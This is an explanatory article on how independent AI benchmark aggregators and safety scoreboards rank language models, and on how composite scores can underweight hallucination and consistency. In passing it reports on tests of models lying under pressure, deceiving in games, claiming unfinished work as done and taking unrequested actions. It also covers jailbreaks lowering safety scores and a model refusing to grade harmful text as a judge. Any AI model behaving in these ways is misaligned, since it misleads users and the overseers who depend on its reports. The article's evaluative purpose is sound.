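# How independent AI benchmark rankings shape views of model reliability

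## What are benchmark aggregators, and who runs them?

A benchmark aggregator is an organisation that tests or ranks artificial intelligence models it did not build and publishes the results side by side. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many companies now offer them, and new versions arrive every few weeks. Comparing them is slow and expensive for a business, but aggregators usually publish their comparisons for free.

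Benchmark aggregators use results from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that let people compare models. A well-known example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics, on which a model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right. A leaderboard is a public list of models ranked by score. Some aggregators also publish a composite index, which is a weighted average of a model's scores on several benchmarks.

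### Capability, reliability and safety

Capability is what a model can do when it succeeds. Reliability is how consistently it is right, and whether it signals when it can't answer. Suppose a tenant pastes a lease into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The model explains the break clause better than most letting agents could. The tenant then asks how soon the landlord must return the deposit, which the lease does not cover, and the model answers "14 days" just as confidently. Asked again the next morning, it answers "30 days". This model is very capable but not very reliable. Safety concerns whether the model would help someone do harm, such as helping the tenant forge a payslip or, far more seriously, helping someone build a weapon, and what precautions its developer has taken. A model that answers every deposit question correctly could still help with both the forgery and the weapon.

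Peter Gostev of Arena, an aggregator that ranks models by public vote, gave more than 80 models questions with nonsensical premises in a test called BullshitBench. The best model clearly challenged the premise 91% of the time, and the worst did so 2% of the time. A model that doesn't clearly challenge the premise may well give a confident, detailed answer to a question that has no answer, and a reader who judges by fluency would have little warning.

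### Why outsiders run the tests

Developers who publish benchmark scores for their own models also choose the prompts and settings. Google's December 2023 launch of Gemini shows how much that choice can matter. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) announced that the largest version, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts, who scored 89.8%.

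The technical paper by the Gemini Team at Google, *Gemini* (2023), explains where the 90.0% came from. For each question the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer 32 times. If enough of the 32 answers agreed, the testers took the answer they agreed on. If not, they fell back on the model's single most likely answer, given without written reasoning. They had set the threshold for "enough" on a separate batch of questions. The paper also reports a more conventional procedure, "5-shot", in which the prompt contains five example questions with their answers. The two procedures put Gemini Ultra and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in opposite orders:

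| Procedure on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 sampled answers per question | 90.04% | 87.29% |
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% |

Changing the procedure shifted Gemini Ultra's score by more than six points, over twice the gap between it and GPT-4 under either procedure. Gemini Ultra beat the human experts under only one of the two. Google reported both sets of scores in its paper, but its product page compared Gemini Ultra's 90.0% with GPT-4's 5-shot 86.4%, with a footnote saying that the prompting techniques differed.

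Micah Hill-Smith, co-founder of the aggregator Artificial Analysis, cites this episode as one reason his company runs the tests itself. He gets a detail slightly wrong in Latent Space's podcast interview *Artificial Analysis* (2026). He recalls Google giving the model 32 worked examples in every topic, but the paper describes 32 sampled answers to each question.

Scores for the same model can differ even when no one is trying to promote it. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. Epoch AI, a research institute that also acts as an aggregator, ran the same test 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take three points. It attributes the difference to settings, and complains that testers often fail to report the prompt they used or the "temperature", which controls how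 random a model's answers are.

A benchmark score depends on the testing procedure as well as the model, so it would be a mistake to treat Epoch AI's 55% as the true score and Anthropic's 65% as inflated. Aggregators are useful mainly because they apply the same procedure to every model, but they still have to choose that procedure. Epoch AI gives no credit for answers in the wrong format, so Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from blind guessing. In the Latent Space interview, Hill-Smith describes another policy for reasoning tests, in which a second language model finds the answer, however untidily the first one wrote it. Both policies are defensible, but they would probably have given Yi-34B-Chat quite different scores.

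### Batteries of tests: Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI

Artificial Analysis grew out of a legal research assistant that Hill-Smith was building in 2023. He kept having to work out which model was good enough, fast enough and cheap enough for each step, and almost nobody was publishing independent figures on all three. He and George Cameron, both former consultants, built a comparison site as a side project and launched it in January 2024, when all its testing cost hundreds of dollars. Two years later they had just over 20 staff. Artificial Analysis now reports that it has benchmarked more than 500 models, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, the *Financial Times* and the US Federal Reserve among the organisations that publicly cite its work. These figures do not include a count of readers.

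The company puts the same questions to every model under the same conditions and combines the results into a composite score called the Intelligence Index. The version that the founders discussed in January 2026 used ten benchmarks, and a successor was in preparation. What such an index measures depends heavily on the weight given to each test. Because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, the company repeats its tests until the index has a margin of error of about one point either way, at 95% confidence. That margin accounts for variation between runs but doesn't indicate whether the ten benchmarks were well chosen.

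Developers sometimes give the company private access to test a model before launch, which raises the concern that the public will later get a weaker one. To check for this, Hill-Smith and Cameron use what they call a mystery shopper policy. They open accounts that do not carry the company's domain name and rerun the tests as ordinary customers. They tell developers about the policy in advance, and Hill-Smith says none has objected, since each wants assurance that its rivals cannot cheat either.

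Epoch AI, which Jaime Sevilla and colleagues founded in 2022, studies trends in AI, and benchmarking is one part of that work. It runs some tests itself, including GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath, which consists of extremely hard mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real faults in software. For tests that would cost too much to run, Epoch AI takes results from outside sources, preferably the official leaderboards, and says it has less insight into those numbers. For several of its own tests, readers can open a log and see every question, every answer and how each answer was marked. The logs help readers understand why a model scored as it did, and could show, for example, that a score of 15% reflected bad formatting.

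### Votes: Arena

Arena asks the public to compare models. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or neither. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. This method, called pairwise voting, needs no answer key, so it can cover requests that have no single right answer, such as a wedding toast or a holiday plan.

The site opened on 24 April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its founders were Wei-Lin Chiang, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Ion Stoica, according to the entry *Arena (AI platform)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. It was later renamed LMArena, became a company in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. In June 2026, Angelopoulos reported more than 10 million monthly visitors, 82 million votes and 700 million conversations in *$100M in eight months*.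 By October the company claimed tens of millions of monthly visitors, the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). All these figures come from Arena itself. The June totals amount to roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because visitors can also chat with a model of their choice. The rankings are therefore based on the minority of conversations in which somebody voted.

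To turn votes into a ranking, the founders borrowed from chess. An Elo score is a rating in which the gap between two players predicts how often one will beat the other. For two models the formula is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Here P is the probability that a voter prefers the higher-rated model, leaving ties aside, and "gap" is that model's lead in points. If the lead is 10 points, 10 divided by 400 is 0.025, and 10 to the power of −0.025 is about 0.944, so P is 1/1.944, or 51.4%. Out of every 1,000 voters with a preference, about 514 would choose the higher-rated model and 486 the other.

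| Lead in points | How often voters prefer the leader |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

A small lead on Arena means very little to an individual user. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), published in December 2023 by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo ratings of 1112 and 1106. With that gap, users would be expected to prefer the higher-rated version 50.9% of the time. Small leads are also hard to establish. If two models met only each other and every vote were independent, it would take around 4,600 votes to distinguish a 51.4% preference from a coin toss with the usual 95% confidence. Arena therefore publishes confidence intervals with its scores and marks models as tied when the intervals do not separate them.

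The scoring method has changed since the launch. At first the site updated ratings after each vote, as chess federations do after a game, and a win over an equally rated model added two points. The blogger realcwl worked through the arithmetic and points out that this method gives recent votes more weight than old ones, so the same votes in reverse order can produce a noticeably different ranking. That makes some sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but much less for a model that stays the same from one week to the next. In late 2023 the team switched to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that takes all the votes together and finds the set of strengths that best fits them. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. The team rescales the scores and adds 1,000 so that they still look like chess ratings, a step that Arena describes as "purely cosmetic".

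The votes measure preference. According to The Next Web's *Who decides the best AI?* (2026), voters respond to tone, clarity and length as well as usefulness, and a vote does not establish that an answer was factually correct. When LMArena relaunched in 2025, however, it described its purpose as "evaluating and improving AI reliability". Pairwise voting is poorly suited to that purpose. The tenant with the deposit question has no way of knowing whether 14 days or 30 is right, and may well vote for whichever answer reads better.

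Arena now also tracks whether models finish long tasks and how often they make things up while doing them. According to IT之家, it added a preliminary leaderboard in October 2026 for alignment, meaning how well a model's conduct matches what people want from it. The leaderboard measures whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source, or claim to have finished work that they have not.

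### Grades: the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute is a borderline case of an aggregator because it grades companies rather than models. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others founded the nonprofit in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. Since December 2024 it has published the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts gives leading AI developers letter grades for their safety practices. The panel bases its grades on published policies, test results and the companies' replies to a questionnaire.

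Expert grading can cover matters that exam questions and public votes do not, such as whether a company has a plan for a dangerous model or protects employees who raise concerns. But the grades depend on the judgement of a small panel and on how much each company discloses. The institute also campaigns on AI, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The grades can still be sound, but they do not measure how often a company's chatbot is right.

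### From test to decision

Most people never see the tests. A tester runs a benchmark and records a score, along with the settings and the margin of error. An aggregator may combine that score with others into an index, which a journalist or marketing department then turns into a headline about the new number one. Managers pick suppliers, investors buy shares, developers decide what to train for next, and officials draft rules based on that headline. Detail can be lost at every step. Google described the 32 sampled answers in full in its technical paper, reduced them to a footnote about prompting on its product page, and left them out of the launch-day sentence about outperforming human experts, which was the one most likely to be repeated.

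## How much of a capability index measures reliability?

On a strict count, 5% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index measures reliability, through a score for how rarely a model makes something up when it can't answer correctly. A more generous count is 10%. Nearly everything else in the index measures capability, such as whether a model can repair software, solve physics problems or put together a business report.

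### Nine tests, one number

In its methodology for version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis lists nine tests in four categories, with each category worth 25% of the total. The company has since posted a minor update, 5.0.2, on its site, also with nine tests.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce documents for long business projects | 15% | 1 |
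| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out office workflows in simulated apps | 5% | 1 |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% | 5 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make changes to real open-source software | 15% | 3 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do technical jobs by typing commands | 10% | 3 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out research workflows by typing commands | 15% | 3 |
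| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | 5 |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions or decline | 15% | 1 |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard academic questions | 10% | 1 |

The company puts each result on a scale from 0 to 100, multiplies it by its benchmark's weight and adds up the weighted scores. A model that scores 46% on FrontierCode, the best result when version 5 launched in October 2026, earns 6.9 of that benchmark's 15 points.

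AA-Briefcase results are Elo scores, so the company converts them to percentages before adding them to the index. Language models check each document against a list of requirements and compare pairs of documents for the quality of their analysis and presentation. The company combines these judgements into one rating, subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A rating of 500 or less counts as 0%, and 2,500 or more as 100%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the test in October with a rating of 1,812, which converts to 65.6% and earns 9.8 of the 15 points. A gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. The company freezes each model's rating when it adds the model, so adding later models doesn't change older index scores.

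The choice of tests can change the ranking even if the models stay the same. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on 30 September, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis removed three tests from its index, added two and upgraded three others. In the new version, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Argon scored 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

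### Where reliability enters the score

The clearest measure of reliability in the index is the 5% given for not hallucinating, which comes from AA-Omniscience. Hallucinating here means giving a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

AutomationBench-AA, worth another 5%, covers a different kind of reliability. It has 657 office tasks in simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Each task has objectives, which the model must achieve, and may have guardrails, which it must not break. A model that breaks a guardrail scores zero for the task. Otherwise, it scores the percentage of objectives it completed. For example, a task to send a reminder to every customer with an overdue invoice might have a guardrail against contacting customers who have paid. A model that reminds every late payer but also one customer who has paid would then score zero.

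That penalty is harsh for a single task but has little effect on the index. A model that broke a guardrail in one task out of ten would lose at most ten percentage points on AutomationBench-AA, or half a point on the index. The published score also doesn't separate unfinished work from broken guardrails. Argon led the test in October with 78%, but that figure alone doesn't show how much of the missing 22% came from each.

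Several other tests give no credit for work with a serious flaw. On GDP.pdf, an attempt counts only if it meets every criterion for the task, and the 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria, an average of nearly 13 each. A model that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 13 in 51% of its attempts. The best score in October was 33%. Under rules like this, an attempt can fail because of a careless mistake or because the task is too hard for the model, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

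The other part of AA-Omniscience, worth 10%, is accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. It belongs with the capability scores because it measures knowledge, much as HLE-Diamond does, and guessing can raise it. Counting it as reliability would bring the reliability share to 20%.

### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the test, which the company built itself. An automated system drew questions from authoritative publications on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Each question was meant to be answerable only by an expert and to have one short, exact answer. One question is which Privy Council case decided in 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions.

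The model answers from memory, without a search engine or documents. It is told that it should answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than being wrong. A second language model sorts the answers into four groups. If the question is the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as declining.

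The company calculates three main figures from these groups:

- Accuracy = correct ÷ all questions
- Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + declined)
- Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate excludes questions the model answered correctly, so it measures what the model does when it lacks the right answer, not how often it is wrong overall.

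Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 shows the difference. It ranks first on the Intelligence Index with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. It also has the highest accuracy (79%) and net score (67) in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Those two figures imply that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it doesn't answer correctly, is therefore about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

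Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives figures for three other models. The table converts them all to approximate results per 1,000 questions and shows how many of the 15 index points each model would earn.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Hallucination rate | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 790 | 120 | 90 | 57% | 10.0 |
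| Claude Opus 5.5 | 650 | 175 | 175 | 50% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 46 | 374 | 11% | 10.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 21 | 499 | 4% | 9.6 |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it gets more questions right. Carbon gets far fewer questions right than Fable 5.2 but is far more likely to decline when it doesn't have the answer. Excluding declined questions and partly correct answers, about 13% of Fable 5.2's answers are wrong, compared with 7% for Carbon and 21% for Opus 5.5.

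Which model someone should trust depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The net score treats one wrong answer as cancelling one right answer, and Fable 5.2 beats Carbon by 67 to 54. If a wrong answer did three times as much harm as a right answer did good, Carbon would come out slightly ahead. Fable 5.2 is therefore the better choice for a pub quiz, while a pharmacist checking doses from memory might prefer Carbon, although looking up the doses would be safer than either.

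Highly ranked models have hallucinated often before. When version 4.0 of the index came out in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was close behind the two leaders. VentureBeat reported that it had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, 54%, and a hallucination rate of 88%. Two months earlier, Jackson and colleagues had compared AA-Omniscience, their new test, with the index of the time, which did not yet include it. They found that a high index score did not reliably mean low hallucination. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index and badly on the test's net score, while Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, did the reverse.

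### What a 5% weight is worth

A model can gain two index points in any of these ways:

| Improvement | Weight | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate falls by 40 percentage points | 5% | 2 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy rises by 20 percentage points | 10% | 2 |
| FrontierCode score rises by about 13 percentage points | 15% | 2 |
| AA-Briefcase rating rises by about 267 Elo points | 15% | 2 |

If a model's hallucination rate fell by 40 percentage points, it could go from giving wrong answers to half the questions it can't answer, rather than declining, to doing so for a tenth of them. This large improvement would raise the index by as much as a moderate improvement in coding.

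Two points can still decide first place when the leaders are close. Carbon took the lead on 28 October with 59 points, ahead of Opus 5.5 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 57. Both rivals had hallucination rates of 50%, compared with 11% for Carbon. That 39-percentage-point difference accounted for 1.95 index points. If Carbon had hallucinated as often as Opus 5.5, with its accuracy unchanged, it would have scored about 57 and missed first place.

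A model with a bigger lead can hallucinate more without losing its rank. If Fable 5.2 gave a wrong answer to every question it now misses or declines, its hallucination rate would rise to 100%, but its index score would fall by only about two points, to 63. That is still higher than the 61 that put Gemini 4 Neon third in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

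The weighting has also shifted against reliability. In version 4.0, accuracy and hallucination each had a weight of 6.25%. Accuracy now has 10% and hallucination 5%, so gaining a percentage point of accuracy counts twice as much as cutting the hallucination rate by one. This affects whether a developer gains by training a model to guess. Swapping the two current weights would shrink Fable 5.2's lead over Carbon from about five points to about two.

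### Right on average and right every time

The tenant in the previous section asked the same question on two mornings and got two different answers. An index built on averages would largely fail to measure that inconsistency.

Artificial Analysis scores most of its tests by pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. When it runs a task three or five times, it averages the attempts. If two models each try ten tasks five times, the first might solve eight tasks on every attempt and never solve the other two, while the second solves every task on four of its five attempts. Both would score 80%, so the average would not show that the first model's results are more consistent from one attempt to the next.

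| | Successful attempts | Average score | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40 of 50 | 80% | 8 of 10 |
| Second model | 40 of 50 | 80% | 0 of 10 |

The index would give these models the same score, but a company would have to use them differently. It could give the first model the eight tasks it always solves and leave the other two to its staff, while it would have to check everything the second model did. Repeated runs make the average score more precise, but the average still doesn't measure consistency.

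*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency directly. The researchers, who work at Google, wanted questions that people find easy and leading models sometimes get wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model in a trial group had failed it, then wrote variants that changed details such as the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture. Four people tried each original question, and the researchers dropped it and its variants unless at least three answered correctly. The final set had 544 questions in 136 families of four. On the original questions in those families, individual people were right 91% of the time.

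The team put every question to 18 models six times. For each family, they calculated the chance that a model would get all four questions right four times each, or 16 out of 16.

A single wrong answer can greatly lower a model's score. Suppose a model answers each of the four questions in a family six times and gets one of the 24 answers wrong, for an average of 96%. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six answers to the question it missed once, and only five of them leave out the wrong answer, so the model's score for the family is one in three.

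The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. When all 16 answers had to be right, they averaged 86%. The top three models on the Intelligence Index in mid-November fared as follows:

| Model | Place on the Intelligence Index | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times | Place on Humanity's First Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1st | 93.4% | 73.7% | 9th |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2nd | 97.8% | 92.4% | 1st |
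| Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd | 96.8% | 85.8% | 3rd |

Fable 5.2 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by about four percentage points on single tries and by almost 19 on consistency. The consistency gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margins of error are roughly seven points for Fable 5.2 and four for Astra. The index is still some guide to consistency, because Astra and Neon do well on both lists, and Kelly and colleagues found that developers' larger models were generally more consistent than their smaller ones.

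The researchers deliberately collected questions that models get wrong, so the 86% figure does not mean that leading models fail 14% of simple requests. On average, about half of the shortfall came from consistent rather than erratic failures, in which a model got a question wrong on all six attempts, often while answering the other three questions in the family perfectly. A developer could reproduce these failures, even though they would baffle a user.

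The ability to read images also affects the results. More than half the questions include a picture, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading one. The Intelligence Index consists mostly of text, so the two rankings would differ somewhat even if neither measured consistency. Fable 5.2 and Neon both scored 83% on reasoning and language, while on pictures Fable 5.2 scored 62% and Neon 77%. But Fable 5.2 also trailed Neon, 83% to 98%, on mathematics and following rules, where most questions are plain text.

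The researchers work for the company that makes Neon, which might have biased the result, but OpenAI's models took first and second place. The researchers counted refusals as failures, and only Anthropic's models refused. Even if every refusal and technical failure had been counted as correct, Fable 5.2 would have risen only to eighth.

### The case for a capability index

Artificial Analysis doesn't present the index as a measure of reliability. It calls the index "our composite measure of model capabilities" in the version 5 announcement, and warns in the methodology that it may not suit every use. The index can be a valid measure of capability without measuring reliability, just as a driving test can measure skill without measuring whether someone will drive drunk.

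The company also publishes the component scores. Readers who care most about bluffing can sort the AA-Omniscience page by hallucination rate. The announcement of version 5 listed the leader on each of the nine tests, and six models led at least one. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model designs, uses the index as a broad check on new releases and shows the four category scores beside the total. Mistral Large 4 scores 26 overall, with 41 for knowledge work, 19 for coding, 13 for science and 32 for general knowledge. The science score would be much more informative than the total for someone choosing a model to help in a laboratory.

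Some of Artificial Analysis's strictest reliability tests are not in the index. In AA-AnalystAgent, a test of data analysis, a model gets credit only if it is right on all five attempts. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if the rest is good. The company's separate Decision Index covers hallucination and checks whether a model sticks to its decision when the options are reordered or reworded. Artificial Analysis therefore measures reliability often, but has chosen to leave most of those measurements out of its best-known number.

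That choice is reasonable because a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. A model that declined every question on AA-Omniscience would have a hallucination rate of zero and earn all five index points for that measure. In practice, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the company's current list, at 8%. An index that gave hallucination a weight of 50% could push models that know little and rarely answer towards the top. The net score is less vulnerable, since declining every question scores zero. But most models had negative scores when the test launched, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledged that a model that never answered would have ranked fourth out of the 36 they tested.

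That is a good argument against a very large weight, but it doesn't justify one as small as 5%. With a weight of 10% or 15%, a model with no knowledge would still score close to zero on the other eight tests and finish near the bottom. The company could also add a test that requires success on every attempt, which a model cannot pass by declining to answer.

Openness is also a weaker defence than it seems. The methodology mentions the index's limits but then calls the index "a more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric", which encourages people to use the total as a general guide to which model is best. Someone who sees only that Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Carbon scores 60 cannot tell that Fable 5.2 is about five times as likely as Carbon to make up an answer when it lacks the correct one.

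## What do safety scoreboards measure, and do they agree?

None of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index checks whether a model would help someone do harm. Other scoreboards cover safety, but they measure different things. The Center for AI Safety, Stanford University and the engineering consortium MLCommons test how models behave, while the Future of Life Institute grades how companies behave. Mostly the same developers are at the top and bottom of these scoreboards, but the rankings in between differ. Alibaba's model has the best score on Stanford's scoreboard, for example, but the Future of Life Institute gives the company a D-.

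### The Risk Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, launched its Risk Index in late 2025. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes the index's six tests. The table adds the range of scores for eight developers' leading models in May 2026, as listed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Lower scores are safer.

| Test | What it measures | Safest score | Least safe score |
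|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | Whether attackers can trick the model into breaking its rules | 41.5 | 90.9 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (refusal set) | Whether it answers hazardous questions about viruses | 42.3 | 100 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (miscalibration) | Whether it is more confident than it should be | 28.1 | 80.5 |
| MASK | Whether it lies under pressure | 9.9 | 58.6 |
| Machiavelli | Whether it deceives others in text-based games | 52.0 | 66.1 |
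| TextQuests Harm | Whether it does wanton harm in adventure games | 3.9 | 26.2 |

The center takes a plain average of the six results to get a score from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ranked safest of the eight models, with (44.5 + 42.3 + 28.1 + 17.1 + 56.0 + 20.8) ÷ 6 = 34.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was second with 42.3 and xAI's Grok 4.3 third with 47.1, followed by models from Z.ai (54.5), Alibaba (56.3), Google (57.7), DeepSeek (60.2) and Mistral (69.3). Several of these developers have since released newer models.

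The tests have equal weight, but those with a wider spread of scores affect the ranking more. The highest and lowest scores on the virology test are almost 58 points apart, which can move a model's average by nearly 10 points. The gap on Machiavelli is only 14 points, so that test can barely change the order. Without the virology test, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would shrink from 7.5 points to 0.6, and Grok would drop from third to fifth. Alibaba's average covers only five tests because its model has no score for Agent Red Teaming. If the model had done as badly on that test as those from Z.ai and DeepSeek, its average would have been between 60 and 62, behind Google's.

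The miscalibration test makes up a sixth of the Risk Index and comes close to measuring reliability. A model that assigns 90% confidence to its answers but gets only half right would score badly on it. This safety index gives more weight to overconfidence than the Intelligence Index gives to hallucination.

### HELM Safety and AILuminate

Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, tested 24 models in 2024 on five existing benchmarks:

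- SimpleSafetyTests consists of 100 blunt requests for help with things like violence and self-harm.
- HarmBench covers a wider range of harmful requests, such as writing a scam email.
- AnthropicRedTeam reuses prompts from people who were trying to provoke harmful answers.
- BBQ is a multiple-choice test of whether a model relies on stereotypes.
- XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and penalises a model for refusing the harmless ones.

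BBQ has an answer key. For the other four benchmarks, two LLM judges (GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) rate each answer. The researchers then average the five results on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. They also tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranked as the safest of the 24 models, as a judge, but it often refused to grade harmful text and graded only 73% of one set of answers.

Most of the harmful requests are direct, which makes the test fairly easy. When Kaiyom and colleagues added jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's safeguards, HarmBench scores fell by an average of 26% across nine models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 0.63 to 0.28. The researchers warned that their scoreboard was "not able to designate models as safe".

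HELM Safety is now mostly of historical interest. Stanford AIMS's pages on four of the benchmark's five tests (*SimpleSafetyTests*, *HarmBench*, *Anthropic Red Team* and *XSTest*) mark them as saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* announced that from 1 June 2026 volunteers would keep the software running but add no new evaluations to the leaderboards.

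MLCommons launched AILuminate in December 2024. Its working group included academics, civil society representatives and staff from companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). The benchmark covers 12 hazards, from weapons and child sexual exploitation to defamation and unqualified medical advice. For each language, MLCommons has 12,000 public prompts for practice and another 12,000 private ones for the official grade. A group of specialised language models flags the answers that break the rules.

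MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that the grades are relative to a reference point, which combines the two safest small models that anyone can download. A system earns "Very Good" if it gives less than half as many bad answers as the reference, "Good" if it gives between half and 1.5 times as many, "Fair" if it gives between 1.5 and three times as many, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. Only "Excellent" has a fixed standard, fewer than one bad answer in 1,000, and none of the 15 listed systems met it.

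A relative grade can sound more reassuring than it should. In the charts in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft test of resistance to jailbreaks, a system is rated "Good" if 7.7% to 23.1% of its answers are bad. A chatbot could therefore give a harmful answer to one request in five and still be "Good". Under attack, none of the 39 systems scored above "Good", and 35 got a lower grade than they had without the attack.

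MLCommons still maintains AILuminate and is adding languages, but neither its published English grades nor its draft jailbreak test can help a buyer choose between today's leading models. The grades cover models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The draft doesn't name the systems it tested, and MLCommons warns that the test's automated graders make too many errors for high-stakes decisions. MLCommons planned a full version of the jailbreak test for early 2026 but was still offering the draft in June.

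### Grading the companies

For the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. Five of them returned its questionnaire. The institute sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts in AI and governance then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, and could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute turned the letters into numbers (an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and so on), averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

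Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) followed, each with a C. Meta got a D+ (1.32), and Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba (0.87) each got a D-. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed. The letter grades are consistent with rounding the scores down. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, though one passage of the institute's report gives it that grade. xAI missed a D- by 0.05 points.

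An overall grade can hide large differences between domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | Alibaba | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | F | D- |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C- | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | D- | D |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | D- | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | D | D |
| **Overall** | **37** | **C+** | **D-** | **F** |

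Anthropic's C+ combines a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for its plans to control AI that might match or exceed human abilities. Readers worried about secrecy should draw quite different conclusions from the overall grade than readers worried about losing control of AI.

Only four of the 37 indicators come from benchmarks of model behaviour, and all four are in the current harms domain. If a reviewer weighted that domain's nine indicators equally, the four would determine about 7% of the overall grade. The other indicators rely heavily on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that has good practices but doesn't disclose them.

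### The same developers side by side

The Risk Index and HELM Safety columns show scores from May 2026. The HELM scores date from just before its leaderboards closed to new entries. The AILuminate column shows the grade of each developer's main 2024 model, where there is one.

| Developer | Risk Index (lower is safer) | HELM Safety (higher is safer) | AILuminate | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
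| Anthropic | 34.8 (1st) | 0.96 (3rd) | Very Good | C+ (1st) |
| OpenAI | 42.3 (2nd) | 0.97 (2nd) | Good | C (2nd) |
| Google | 57.7 (6th) | 0.87 (joint 4th) | Good | C (3rd) |
| Meta | – | – | Good | D+ (4th) |
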